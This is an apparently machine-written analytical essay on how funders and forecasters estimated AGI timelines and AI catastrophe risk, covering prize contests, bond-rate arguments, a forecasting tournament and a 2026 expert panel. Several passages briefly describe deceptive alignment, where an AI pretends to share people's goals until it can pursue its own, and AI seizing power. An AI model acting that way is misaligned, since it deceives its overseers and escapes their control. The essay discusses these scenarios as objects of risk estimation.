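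The fund defined AGI as any AI that would change the world as much as having AI do any human job for $25 an hour or less would. The probabilities were those of Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, and according to a footnote, his team and its donors might not share them. He called them fair betting odds and didn't claim to have derived them from a detailed model.

Beckstead gave his reasons in about a page. On the risk of catastrophe, he mostly pointed to Carlsmith's report, finding its premises reasonable and its total estimate perhaps somewhat low. Carlsmith originally put the risk at 5 percent, with a 65 percent chance that the dangerous systems are possible by 2070. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a risk of about 8 percent if those systems are possible by then. His revised estimate of more than 10 percent gives more than 15 percent, if the 65 percent still holds.

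On timelines, Beckstead started from a rough prior, the probability he would assign before looking at AI in detail. He preferred a version by Davidson that gave an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036. He then allowed for continuing progress in hardware and algorithms, and for great uncertainty about how much computation AGI would need. Deep learning had impressed him enough that he couldn't rule out AGI within five to ten years, but no argument for such an early date had persuaded him. He described the result as a distribution that falls steadily over the century, with about twice as much probability per year at the start as at the end.

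His description implies a probability of AGI before 2070, which he didn't state. If the yearly probability declines in a straight line to half its 2022 level by 2100, and the total is 60 percent, then the chance of AGI is about 19 percent before 2043, close to his stated 20 percent, and about 41 percent before 2070. Multiplying 41 percent by his 15 percent gives roughly a 6 percent chance of catastrophe from AGI built by 2070, close to Carlsmith's original total.

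The fund would judge the entries itself. Beckstead and his colleagues acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit that it had been a mistake. As a check on the fund's fairness, Good Judgment would choose a panel of superforecasters to independently review some of the most popular entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused someone one of the largest prizes, that person would get at least $200,000.

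Nobody found out how well this worked. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, a month before the deadline, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably not be paid and suggested that entrants save their work for a contest Open Philanthropy was planning.

### Objections to the contest

Many readers liked the idea but didn't know what they were supposed to argue against. One had started to write a case for a higher risk without knowing whether it addressed Beckstead's biggest uncertainties. Beckstead had probably read the same arguments, so this reader suspected that the disagreement came from a belief Beckstead hadn't stated. Another pointed out that Open Philanthropy had already paid experts to review the reports Beckstead relied on, and that several had been very critical. One of them, the economist Dietrich Vollrath, had called the probability of explosive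 economic growth "Like 0% low". If those reviews hadn't changed the fund's mind, the reader wanted to know why, and what a new critic should do differently.

Davidson, who had written two of the reports, answered that he had published a response to every review and that the reader had exaggerated how negative the reviews were. Some reviewers had objected to giving one precise probability but did not say whether it was too high or too low. This is a fair defence of the reports, but a person who rejects the whole approach would still have to persuade the funder of more than someone who disputes one input, and so has less reason to enter. The contest was therefore likely to miss some of the people who disagreed most.

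Michael Dickens, another commenter, noticed that changing the fund's estimate of the risk of catastrophe would also change the risk itself, because the fund's spending was meant to reduce it. Suppose the risk is 40 percent with no further spending and 30 percent if the fund spends heavily. An entrant who convinces the fund that the risk is 40 percent causes it to spend heavily. The correct forecast is then 30 percent, which is below the 35 percent needed for a prize. One suggested remedy was for the question to ask how high the risk would be if safety efforts stayed at their present level.

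The fund also needed to know how much its money could reduce that risk. One commenter pointed out that cutting the estimated risk from 15 percent to 1.5 percent makes AI safety grants look a tenth as good, and so does raising the estimated cost of solving the problem tenfold. An entrant might find the higher cost much easier to defend, but the rules offered no prize for it. The fund replied that it had started with questions it could judge fairly cleanly.

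A better argument for paying only for large changes is that small ones are worth disproportionately little. If each extra dollar spent on a problem does less good than the last, a funder that considers two scenarios equally likely might split its money equally between them. Raising one scenario's probability to 51 percent would shift 1 percent of the money, and each shifted dollar would do only slightly more good than before. Raising it to 60 percent would shift ten times as much money, and the average benefit of shifting each dollar would be about ten times as large. The larger change would be worth roughly a hundred times as much, so a prize proportional to the change would overpay for small ones.

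### Open Philanthropy's smaller contest

Open Philanthropy (2023) called its contest the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's and offered $225,000 in total, with a top prize of $50,000. Entrants could write about the probability of AGI by 2043, or about the probability of existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. Like the earlier contest, it used a demanding definition of AGI: AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less.

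Open Philanthropy used its own employees as judges and kept their names secret so that entrants could not tailor their entries to one judge's beliefs. It did publish the range of the judges' probability estimates, which was about 10 to 45 percent for AGI by 2043 and about 5 to 50 percent for catastrophe if AGI came by 2070.

The lowest and highest answers Open Philanthropy's judges gave to the first question were 10 and 45 percent, exactly the thresholds at which the Future Fund would have paid $500,000. Beckstead thought that moving from 20 percent to either figure would significantly alter his fund's thinking. The judges' answers on catastrophe were even further apart than the Future Fund's thresholds of 7 and 35 percent. An argument that persuaded the most and least worried judges to agree would have been very valuable, whether it showed the risk to be high or low.

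The rules no longer included thresholds. Two thirds of an entry's score depended on how far it changed a judge's beliefs, and one third on how well it clarified the concepts behind them. Entrants could therefore win without changing anyone's central estimate, for instance by identifying a question worth further research. Open Philanthropy had received 135 entries by the deadline at the end of May 2023. Schukraft announced six winners that September, along with a separate award for a forecasting tournament.

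### The argument from interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish shared first prize for an essay that used bond prices to estimate when investors expect transformative AI. They start from a standard equation in economics:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation). The discount rate ρ measures how much people prefer having money now to later, and includes their chance of dying before then. The variable g is expected economic growth, and σ measures how strongly people want to keep their consumption steady over time.

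People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer, or to kill them before they can spend the money. Those who expect to be richer also have more reason to borrow. Both beliefs make lenders scarcer, which pushes up interest rates. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1 percent, the real interest rate rises from 3 to 31 percent when expected growth rises from 2 to 30 percent a year.

Yet long-term rates were low. The United States could borrow for 30 years at a real rate of 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, and Britain had sold a 50-year bond at minus 2.4 percent in 2021. In the essay's recent data from four rich countries, real rates never exceeded 5 percent and tended to be higher before periods of faster growth.

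Because investors are unsure about AI, the essay next calculates the interest rate they should demand given that uncertainty. In its model, transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. When it does, there is a 15 percent chance that everyone dies, a figure taken from the Future Fund, and an 85 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent. The table shows how much higher the 30-year real interest rate is than in a world where nobody expects transformative AI.

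| Investors' belief about transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% chance by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% chance by 2043 (close to Cotra's 2022 forecast) | about 3 |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13 |

Raising the assumed chance that AI kills everyone from zero to 100 percent increases the predicted rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent.

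Chow and colleagues conclude that either transformative AI is probably far off or investors are badly wrong. They lean towards the first, because anyone who knew that interest rates were too low could bet on a rise. They estimate that if 30-year rates should be three percentage points higher, such bets on US government bonds alone could earn about $1 trillion. They argue that a philanthropist who still believes in short timelines should borrow cheaply now and spend the money on AI safety.

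The evidence is much stronger against very short timelines than against the ones most funders held. With no AI at all, the model predicts a rate of 2.8 percent, which is 1.2 points above the actual rate. Beckstead's 20 percent chance of AGI by 2043 adds only 1.1 points. That is less than the model's existing error, so it would be hard to tell from the rate whether bond investors shared his estimate or ignored AGI entirely. The 30-year rate had also risen by two points during 2022, which the essay attributes mostly to inflation, war and central banks.

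Critics also doubted that the bets would correct the price. A person who bets against bonds profits only if other investors change their minds before AI arrives. After that, the winnings would be worthless if AI kills everyone and would hardly matter if it makes everyone very rich. The essay argues that borrowing to spend now is worthwhile even if prices never adjust. But a small group of believers can't borrow enough to move a $17 trillion market, so the price may mostly reflect trades by people who have never thought about the question.

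Several commenters on Schukraft's announcement were surprised that the essay had won. One thought it was obvious, without looking at interest rates, that investors weren't expecting AGI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had published a rebuttal months earlier and regretted not entering it. Ted Sanders, who had entered the contest, defended the essay. He thought the opinion of people with a lot of money at stake counted for something, because they had strong reasons to be right. He added that even Google had more people working on advertising than on AGI.

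Matthew Barnett raised a more basic doubt about whether expecting transformative AI would push interest rates up at all, since investors might save more if they hoped to live longer or feared being left behind by people who owned more. Maresca (2025) later modelled households that compete for wealth before AI arrives and found that their beliefs could push rates up considerably. But in a newer model of his, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. If that can happen, low rates don't have to mean either that transformative AI is far off or that investors are mistaken.

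### The other five winners

The remaining winners all wrote about AI risk rather than timelines, which surprised Sanders, who had expected an even split between the two questions.

- Quintin Pope, who also won a first prize, disputed the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead of the methods that keep it safe. People who expect this often point to how quickly humans outpaced other animals. Pope argued that the human leap depended on peculiarities of evolution that AI training doesn't share. This points to a lower risk, although one critic replied that even a gradual improvement could be dangerous once AI reaches human level.
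- David Wheaton, who won a second prize, put the chance of deceptive alignment below 1 percent by default. A deceptively aligned AI pretends to share people's goals until it can safely pursue its own. If Wheaton is right, one of the main routes to catastrophe is unlikely.
- Zach Freitas-Groff, the other second-prize winner, estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe or takeover from broad classes of comparable events, without a detailed story about AI. This kind of starting point usually favours a lower risk, since catastrophes on that scale are rare.
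- Michael Cohen won a third prize for arguing that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe from the standpoint of human survival. This lowers the risk only if developers rely on imitation.
- Alex Bates won the other third prize for his argument that low-risk futures are more common than average estimates suggest.

### Ten steps to 0.4 percent

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry that didn't win, put the probability at 0.4 percent, far lower than any judge had. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would have qualified for $1.5 million if they had persuaded the Future Fund. Both worked in AI, Allyn-Feuer as a manager of AI products at the drug company GSK and Sanders as an engineer at OpenAI. They divided the event into ten steps and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have succeeded.

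| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI exist | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
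| AI-caused delay doesn't derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

They knew that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small number, the problem Soares had found in Carlsmith's report. They replied that each of their probabilities was conditional on the earlier steps. For example, they assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories much faster than the world of 2023.

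Paul Christiano asked what it meant to multiply by 70 percent for war, since a war over Taiwan would delay AGI without making it impossible. Sanders agreed that AGI could still arrive by 2043 after such a war. Christiano concluded that the 70 percent must be a correction for how much thinking about war should lower one's estimate. He argued that a list with corrections for things that slow AI down should also include corrections above 100 percent for things that speed it up. He thought the largest omission was AI's help with its own development.

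Later developments have supported this criticism. By 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI assistance was doubling the speed of coding. The probabilities for the first three steps, which reduce the total to less than 4 percent, now look much too low. Sanders had explained the first as a 40 percent chance that, even in 2043, no algorithm could learn nearly any human task with a realistic amount of time and computation. Existing methods have kept improving without a change of paradigm. The lowest probability in the table is for running costs. Cheaper chips and better algorithms together have been cutting the cost of training a model to a given level of performance at least fourfold a year. If running costs fall at a similar rate, an AGI that is a hundred times too expensive becomes affordable in under four years.

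If the first three steps were certain and the other seven stayed as they are, the total would be 10 percent. Removing the step on robots as well raises it to 17 percent, close to Beckstead's figure. The list includes robots because the contest's definition of AGI covers nearly all valuable work, including physical work. But Open Philanthropy had written that it was really interested in the threat to human existence and welcomed essays on related concepts, and an AI may not need to master physical work before it can do research or seize power. None of the last five steps has failed so far, though most of the time to 2043 remains. AGI in this strict sense may still not exist by then, but 0.4 percent was far too low.

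### Did the judges reward comfortable criticism?

In the 2025 discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of having "predictably awarded all of the money" to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk. He thought respectable institutions like to appear open to challenge, but only to challenges that make them look less extreme. He added that events had since moved in the opposite direction from the winning arguments.

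He is right about which way the winners lean. A commenter on the Future Fund's 2022 announcement had predicted something like this, suggesting that a prestigious philanthropy would find it hard to accept very gloomy numbers. But the Future Fund had appointed its superforecasters to guard against the opposite bias, that people who had spent a fortune on AI risk would be reluctant to hear that the risk was small. A funder could find either kind of criticism easier to accept, though Open Philanthropy had put far more money into work that assumes the danger is real than into work that assumes it is remote.

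All six winners were sceptical. If half the good entries had argued for earlier or more dangerous AI, chance alone would produce that result only once in 64 contests. If four fifths of the good entries were sceptical, it would happen about one time in four. There is some reason to expect such an imbalance, because the contest asked for novel considerations and pessimists such as Yudkowsky and Soares had been publishing their arguments for years. Judges who had already rejected those arguments were unlikely to change their minds on reading them again.

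Schukraft cautioned that the judges didn't endorse everything in the winning essays and had rewarded some for arguing clearly for conclusions the judges rejected. He wrote that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners. When a reader asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, he answered that even the judges' views hadn't changed "a ton". In 2025, a commenter replying to Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as they knew, Open Philanthropy ran the contest only because the Future Fund had started one and collapsed, and wasn't excited by the entries.

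Going by these replies, the awards did less harm than Yudkowsky suggests, because prizes that hardly changed anyone's estimate can't have distorted many grants. But the replies don't show that the judging was even-handed. Schukraft also said it wasn't surprising that the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's worldview were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were. But for a judge who gave AGI by 2043 a 10 percent chance, a good argument for 45 percent would have been just as much of a challenge.

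At least one such argument was available: Marius Hobbhahn's critique of Cotra's report, which a reader of the results listed among the contest's neglected highlights. Hobbhahn argued for shorter timelines and had identified what proved to be the report's main flaw, its assumption that algorithmic progress would be slow. His failure to win is the best single piece of evidence for Yudkowsky's charge, although the judges couldn't have known in 2023 how well his critique would hold up.

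Yudkowsky's claim about reality is sound for timelines but unproven for risk. Karnofsky wrote in the same discussion that he now thinks transformative AI is more likely than not by about 2031, but that the top of his range for the chance of catastrophe has fallen to around 50 percent. Open Philanthropy's staff also took short timelines seriously in their own work. Cotra had shortened her median timeline by ten years before the contest opened, and Davidson had published his model with a median of 2043. The judges had heard the case for earlier dates from their own colleagues, which may be why they didn't award prizes to outsiders for making it.

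## Outside forecasters as a check on the funder

When Open Philanthropy announced the contest's winners, it gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate. The institute had recently published the results of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters rated the danger from AI far lower than Open Philanthropy's staff did. Schukraft called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

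Open Philanthropy gave no money specifically for the tournament, which ended in October 2022. That December it recommended two grants to the institute, worth $6.3 million over three years, for future research. The institute therefore had reason to want Open Philanthropy's goodwill when it published the results in 2023, but the participants made their forecasts before those grants.

### How the tournament worked

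The institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some on AI and others on nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. As Alexander explains in *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the experts to contribute knowledge and the superforecasters skill at prediction, and for them to converge on good estimates by talking to each other.

Over the tournament's four stages, participants made their own forecasts, argued about them in teams, and revised them. Each team wrote up its main arguments, and the institute offered prizes for good explanations.

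Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked soon enough to reward accuracy, so for questions about years after 2030 the institute used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants also predicted the answers of the other experts and superforecasters, and scored higher the closer they came. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the people who did best at this gave lower estimates of risk. That would support the lower estimates if people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at forecasting. But the superforecasters beat the experts only because they were better at predicting one another's answers, and they are a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

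In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction meant a fall in population below 5,000. The table gives median estimates. The experts in the AI rows are AI specialists.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
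| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's. If AI took power permanently but left a billion people alive, he would probably count that as an existential catastrophe, but the tournament would not count it as extinction. Some teams argued that millions of people live so remotely that an AI would have little reason to bother killing them. That is a good reason for a low extinction estimate, but it is irrelevant to whether people would lose control.

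A closer comparison comes from a survey after the tournament, in which superforecasters and AI experts estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. The median superforecaster gave 1 percent and the median AI expert 6 percent. On a similar assumption, Open Philanthropy's contest judges had put the chance of existential catastrophe at 5 to 50 percent. Their question covered more outcomes than extinction, but the gap is still large, and even the experts' median is near the bottom of the judges' range.

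Both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers. The superforecasters ranked AI second, behind nuclear weapons, only when the institute asked them after the tournament to divide $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything on these risks. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters thought AI was underfunded at the time, even though they considered nuclear war the more likely catastrophe.

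### Four months without agreement

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the superforecasters and experts did not materially change each other's views. During the tournament, the spread of estimates for when "advanced AI" would arrive shrank by 38 percent among the superforecasters but grew by 35 percent among the AI experts, only nine of whom answered.

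Several participants criticized the format in their comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the reasoning behind their forecast. Another said they had never had a conversation in a comment thread that changed both people's minds, and kept wanting to set up calls. The dropout rate was 51 percent among experts and 19 percent among superforecasters.

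The experts were not a random sample of their fields either. About 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, is closely tied to Open Philanthropy. The superforecasters were therefore the more independent check on the funder.

### The Olympiad and the training runs

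By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on four tests of AI:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
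| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

People quote three different figures for the superforecasters' Olympiad forecast. Yudkowsky gave 1 percent in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. A commenter asked for his source and noted that the tournament's report lists 2025 as the superforecasters' 5th percentile for the date, which implies at least a 5 percent chance by then. The institute's scoring gives 2.3 percent.

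The 2.3 percent figure is the best one to use because it is the probability the institute calculated for the result that occurred. The 5 percent figure is probably a rougher reading of the same answers. Forecasters named the years by which they thought gold had various chances of happening, and whole years are imprecise for an event that came in July. The 1 percent figure has no clear source, though superforecasters gave that answer to another question, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Under any of these figures, superforecasters thought gold by 2025 was very unlikely.

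The forecasts of training costs were worse. Tournament participants forecast how much the computation for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives medians of $35 million for superforecasters and $60 million for experts. Superforecasters expected that cost to reach only $100 million by 2030 and $300 million by 2050.

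The institute's summary of the scoring doesn't include a result for this question, but Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. As another rough check, the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Crox estimated for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 would cost about $75 million at the price Cotra assumed for 2025, more than twice the superforecasters' median. Spending on the largest runs has since grown about 2.5-fold a year, a rate that would take it from $35 million to $100 million in about fourteen months.

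The teams had sensible reasons for their low forecasts. Training costs seemed to have been stuck at around $10 million for several years, technology companies were cutting their budgets, and the Chinchilla result suggested that training text would run short. One team rightly rejected an earlier trend that would have taken the cost to $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than any company could spend. But forecasters on another team started from current costs and applied only a modest multiplier, which proved much too cautious.

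The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The experts did better on AI but worse on some green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which happened in AI but not in hydrogen. Individual forecasters from either group also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend.

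### From missed benchmarks to the risk of extinction

The errors weaken the superforecasters' timelines. Hadshar put the tournament's forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress into an Epoch AI model that resembles Cotra's but doesn't rely on biology. The median year for transformative AI was 2036 with Epoch's inputs, 2052 with the experts' and 2065 with the superforecasters'. The biggest cause of the difference was forecast growth in spending, which superforecasters put at 6 to 11 percent a year.

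The errors are much weaker evidence about what happens once AGI exists. Among people who answered both the tournament question and the later survey, the superforecasters' median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225 percent, rising to 1 percent on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it, so most of the disagreement isn't about timing. These ratios are approximate because the survey did not pay people for accuracy and its wording differed slightly from the tournament's.

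The two kinds of judgement could still be connected. Yudkowsky suggested that superforecasters may have applied the usually sound rule that "nothing ever happens" to a case where it fails. If the same habit produced their low extinction estimates, their failure on the benchmarks is a reason to trust those estimates less. Participants who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for nuclear weapons and biological threats, which is some evidence of a general habit. But the rule that assumes no change did well in the scoring overall, so relying on it wasn't foolish.

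The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-range risk. This is a fairly weak test of Yudkowsky's suggestion, because the accuracy score combined AI questions with ones on energy, bioweapons and nuclear issues. Someone who correctly predicted the Olympiad result could have lost that advantage by being too optimistic about carbon capture.

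Suppose a funder starts out thinking that each group is equally likely to understand AI better. The experts gave Olympiad gold 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did, so the result raises the weight the funder gives the experts from 50 to 79 percent. If it applies that weight in full to the groups' extinction forecasts, its own estimate rises from 1.7 to 2.4 percent. Trusting the experts completely would bring it to 3 percent. The change is small because the experts' higher number already made up most of the average.

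People may also be unable to state risks this low precisely. In a separate survey, members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of this effect but expected it to be weaker among the tournament's participants, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most of the experts had already formed views. One reader replied that even a much weaker effect could change the estimates greatly.

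The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Together, the two groups looked for the questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds the most. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, they expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20.

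The two sides were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave a 40 percent chance. Many of the sceptics therefore took the danger seriously but expected it to develop too slowly to cause a catastrophe this century.

### Why the forecasters were too slow

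Yudkowsky saw the Olympiad forecast as a sign that people tell a funder what it wants to hear. He suspected that Open Philanthropy could pay superforecasters and get a conveniently low number. A commenter found this implausible because the superforecasters were far more sceptical about AI than Open Philanthropy was, and would have given higher numbers if they had wanted to match its opinions. In 2020 Cotra had publicly predicted a $1 billion training run by 2025, almost 30 times the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024. Christiano had given an 8 percent chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, and the commenter thought his view was the best guide to Open Philanthropy's on that question.

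Yudkowsky replied, as he had about the essay contest, that Open Philanthropy might have let the forecasters know it wanted disagreement on the sceptical side. The commenter answered that one could just as easily say Open Philanthropy wanted forecasts more extreme than its own, so that it would look moderate. Since Open Philanthropy's influence could explain forecasts on either side of its own, a forecast on one side is little evidence of that influence.

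The commenter's own explanation was that nearly everyone underestimated AI progress in the early 2020s. The commenter cited, among other examples, forecasts commissioned by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, which were also much too low. The commenter thought Open Philanthropy hadn't paid for these, but Steinhardt said it had, so the forecasts don't rule out Yudkowsky's theory. The commenter also mentioned that some of Open Philanthropy's advisers had earned unusually high returns by betting on faster AI progress than market prices implied. This is better evidence, because investors had no reason to please a foundation.

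Steinhardt added that he had checked his results with some very good forecasters who specialised in AI, and progress had surprised them too. He thought the better forecasters differed from the rest by adjusting quickly after the first surprise. Yudkowsky had thought Olympiad gold unlikely, giving it a 16 percent chance, twice Christiano's figure. He accepted that he should move somewhat towards the view that the superforecasters had given "an honest terrible report".

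That simpler explanation fits better. It accounts for the errors of investors and AI specialists as well as superforecasters, and the tournament's participants finished before the institute received its $6.3 million. Later forecasts also suggest that people learned from the surprise. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two difficult benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, which tests cybersecurity skills.

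Yudkowsky's criticism of how people used the forecasts is harder to dismiss. He thought superforecasters should have known to say "I dunno", and he blamed effective altruists for presenting them as certified experts whom people should believe over MIRI. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. Hadshar warned in 2023 that there was little evidence their skill extended to AI or to forecasts decades ahead.

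### The 2026 panel and its definition of AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year, which asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To qualify, an AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also has to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

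The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 percent chance that this happens before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. When the 20 percent chance that it doesn't is included, the experts' answers imply about a 40 percent chance by 2050 and a 50 percent chance by about 2057.

The superforecasters had become less cautious than the experts, at least about dates. Their average rating of AI's expected impact by 2040, on a scale that compares it with earlier technologies, had also risen about twice as much as the experts' since the summer of 2025. Both groups may still be underestimating near-term progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long software tasks take a skilled person and how often AI completes them. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80 percent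 of the time on tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours at that success rate.

The 2022 tournament shows how much a date depends on the definition. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, sets out the answers to several related questions from the tournament and the survey that followed:

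| Milestone | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| "Advanced AI" that passes four tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person | 50% by 2060 | 50% by 2046 |
| Cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally deep transformation | 13% by 2070 | 20% by 2070 |
| World output growing more than 15% in a year | 3.8% by 2070 | 15% by 2070 |

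A reader could quote the first row to show that superforecasters took AI seriously, or the last row to show the opposite. Not all of the variation comes from the definitions, though. In the same survey, the superforecasters' median probability of 15 percent growth by 2100 was 3 percent, lower than their answer for 2070, even though a later deadline can't make the event less likely.

The same caution applies when comparing the panel's dates with shorter timelines. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, includes forecasts for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Such a system could exist years before AI outperforms professionals in every office job, so an early date for it is consistent with the panel's date of 2050. The gap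 between them depends largely on how much automated coding speeds up the rest of AI research, which Davidson tried to model.

But the definitions don't explain every difference. Kokotajlo's median of 2030 is for AI that matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. That is a higher standard of ability than the panel's, but the panel also requires the AI to be affordable and a majority of experts to agree that it has arrived. Those conditions could add a few years, but probably not twenty. Karnofsky's belief that transformative AI is more likely than not by about 2031 is harder to compare with the panel's forecast, because transformative AI could arrive before AGI. If a funder is worried about transformative AI, the period it needs to prepare for could come well before the panel's date.

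## Whether the estimates decided who was funded

Open Philanthropy had acted on a forecast four years before Cotra's report. In May 2016 Karnofsky wrote that transformative AI had at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. He added that without that belief, AI would probably still have been one of the organisation's causes, but not such a high priority.

In December 2025, Yudkowsky claimed that long timelines and low risk estimates had determined Open Philanthropy's AI grants until ChatGPT came out. Several people who had worked there or alongside its staff disagreed, though not all for the same reasons. Grants and public statements from those years confirm parts of each side's account and contradict other parts.

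### Where the 10 percent came from

Karnofsky looked at expert surveys and long-running trends, and didn't trust either much. The survey he found most useful, by Müller and Bostrom in 2014, asked leading AI researchers when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median year they gave for a 10 percent chance of this was 2024, and the mean was 2034. But he suspected that the respondents had answered without much thought, and that people who engage with such questions are unusually enthusiastic about AI.

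His main evidence was a long series of private conversations with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all close friends of his. (Amodei and Olah later helped found the AI company Anthropic.) With three other researchers, they listed the kinds of reasoning that AI couldn't yet do. The list wasn't clearly long, a single advance might deal with several items, and no item obviously required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the researchers' own guesses suggested a 10 percent chance or more.

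Karnofsky admitted that his friends were not a representative sample, and he didn't expect to convince readers who had not heard the conversations. But he insisted that the number reflected more than a reluctance to rule things out. He said a longer and more varied list of problems could have lowered it a great deal, and he gave other striking predictions, such as meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years, a probability of 5 percent or less.

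In a companion post, Karnofsky explained why a 10 percent chance was enough. Philanthropy often takes a very long time to produce results, especially when it helps a new field to grow, so a donor should treat something that might happen within 20 years as urgent. His biggest doubt about the cause had been that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that nobody could do useful safety research in advance. This worried him less if transformative AI might arrive soon, and he had also come across technical problems that seemed worth working on whenever it arrived.

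He gave no probability for the danger itself. His rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely, because he expected people to take precautions, but that it might be likely enough to matter a great deal given the stakes. He had encountered very wide disagreement about this and thought he might change his mind within a year or two.

By 2021 Karnofsky had a fuller set of figures for transformative AI. He has since said they broadly describe what he had already believed for several years.

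| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Answers he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

His median was about ten years later than Cotra's and almost 30 years later than his present one of about 2031.

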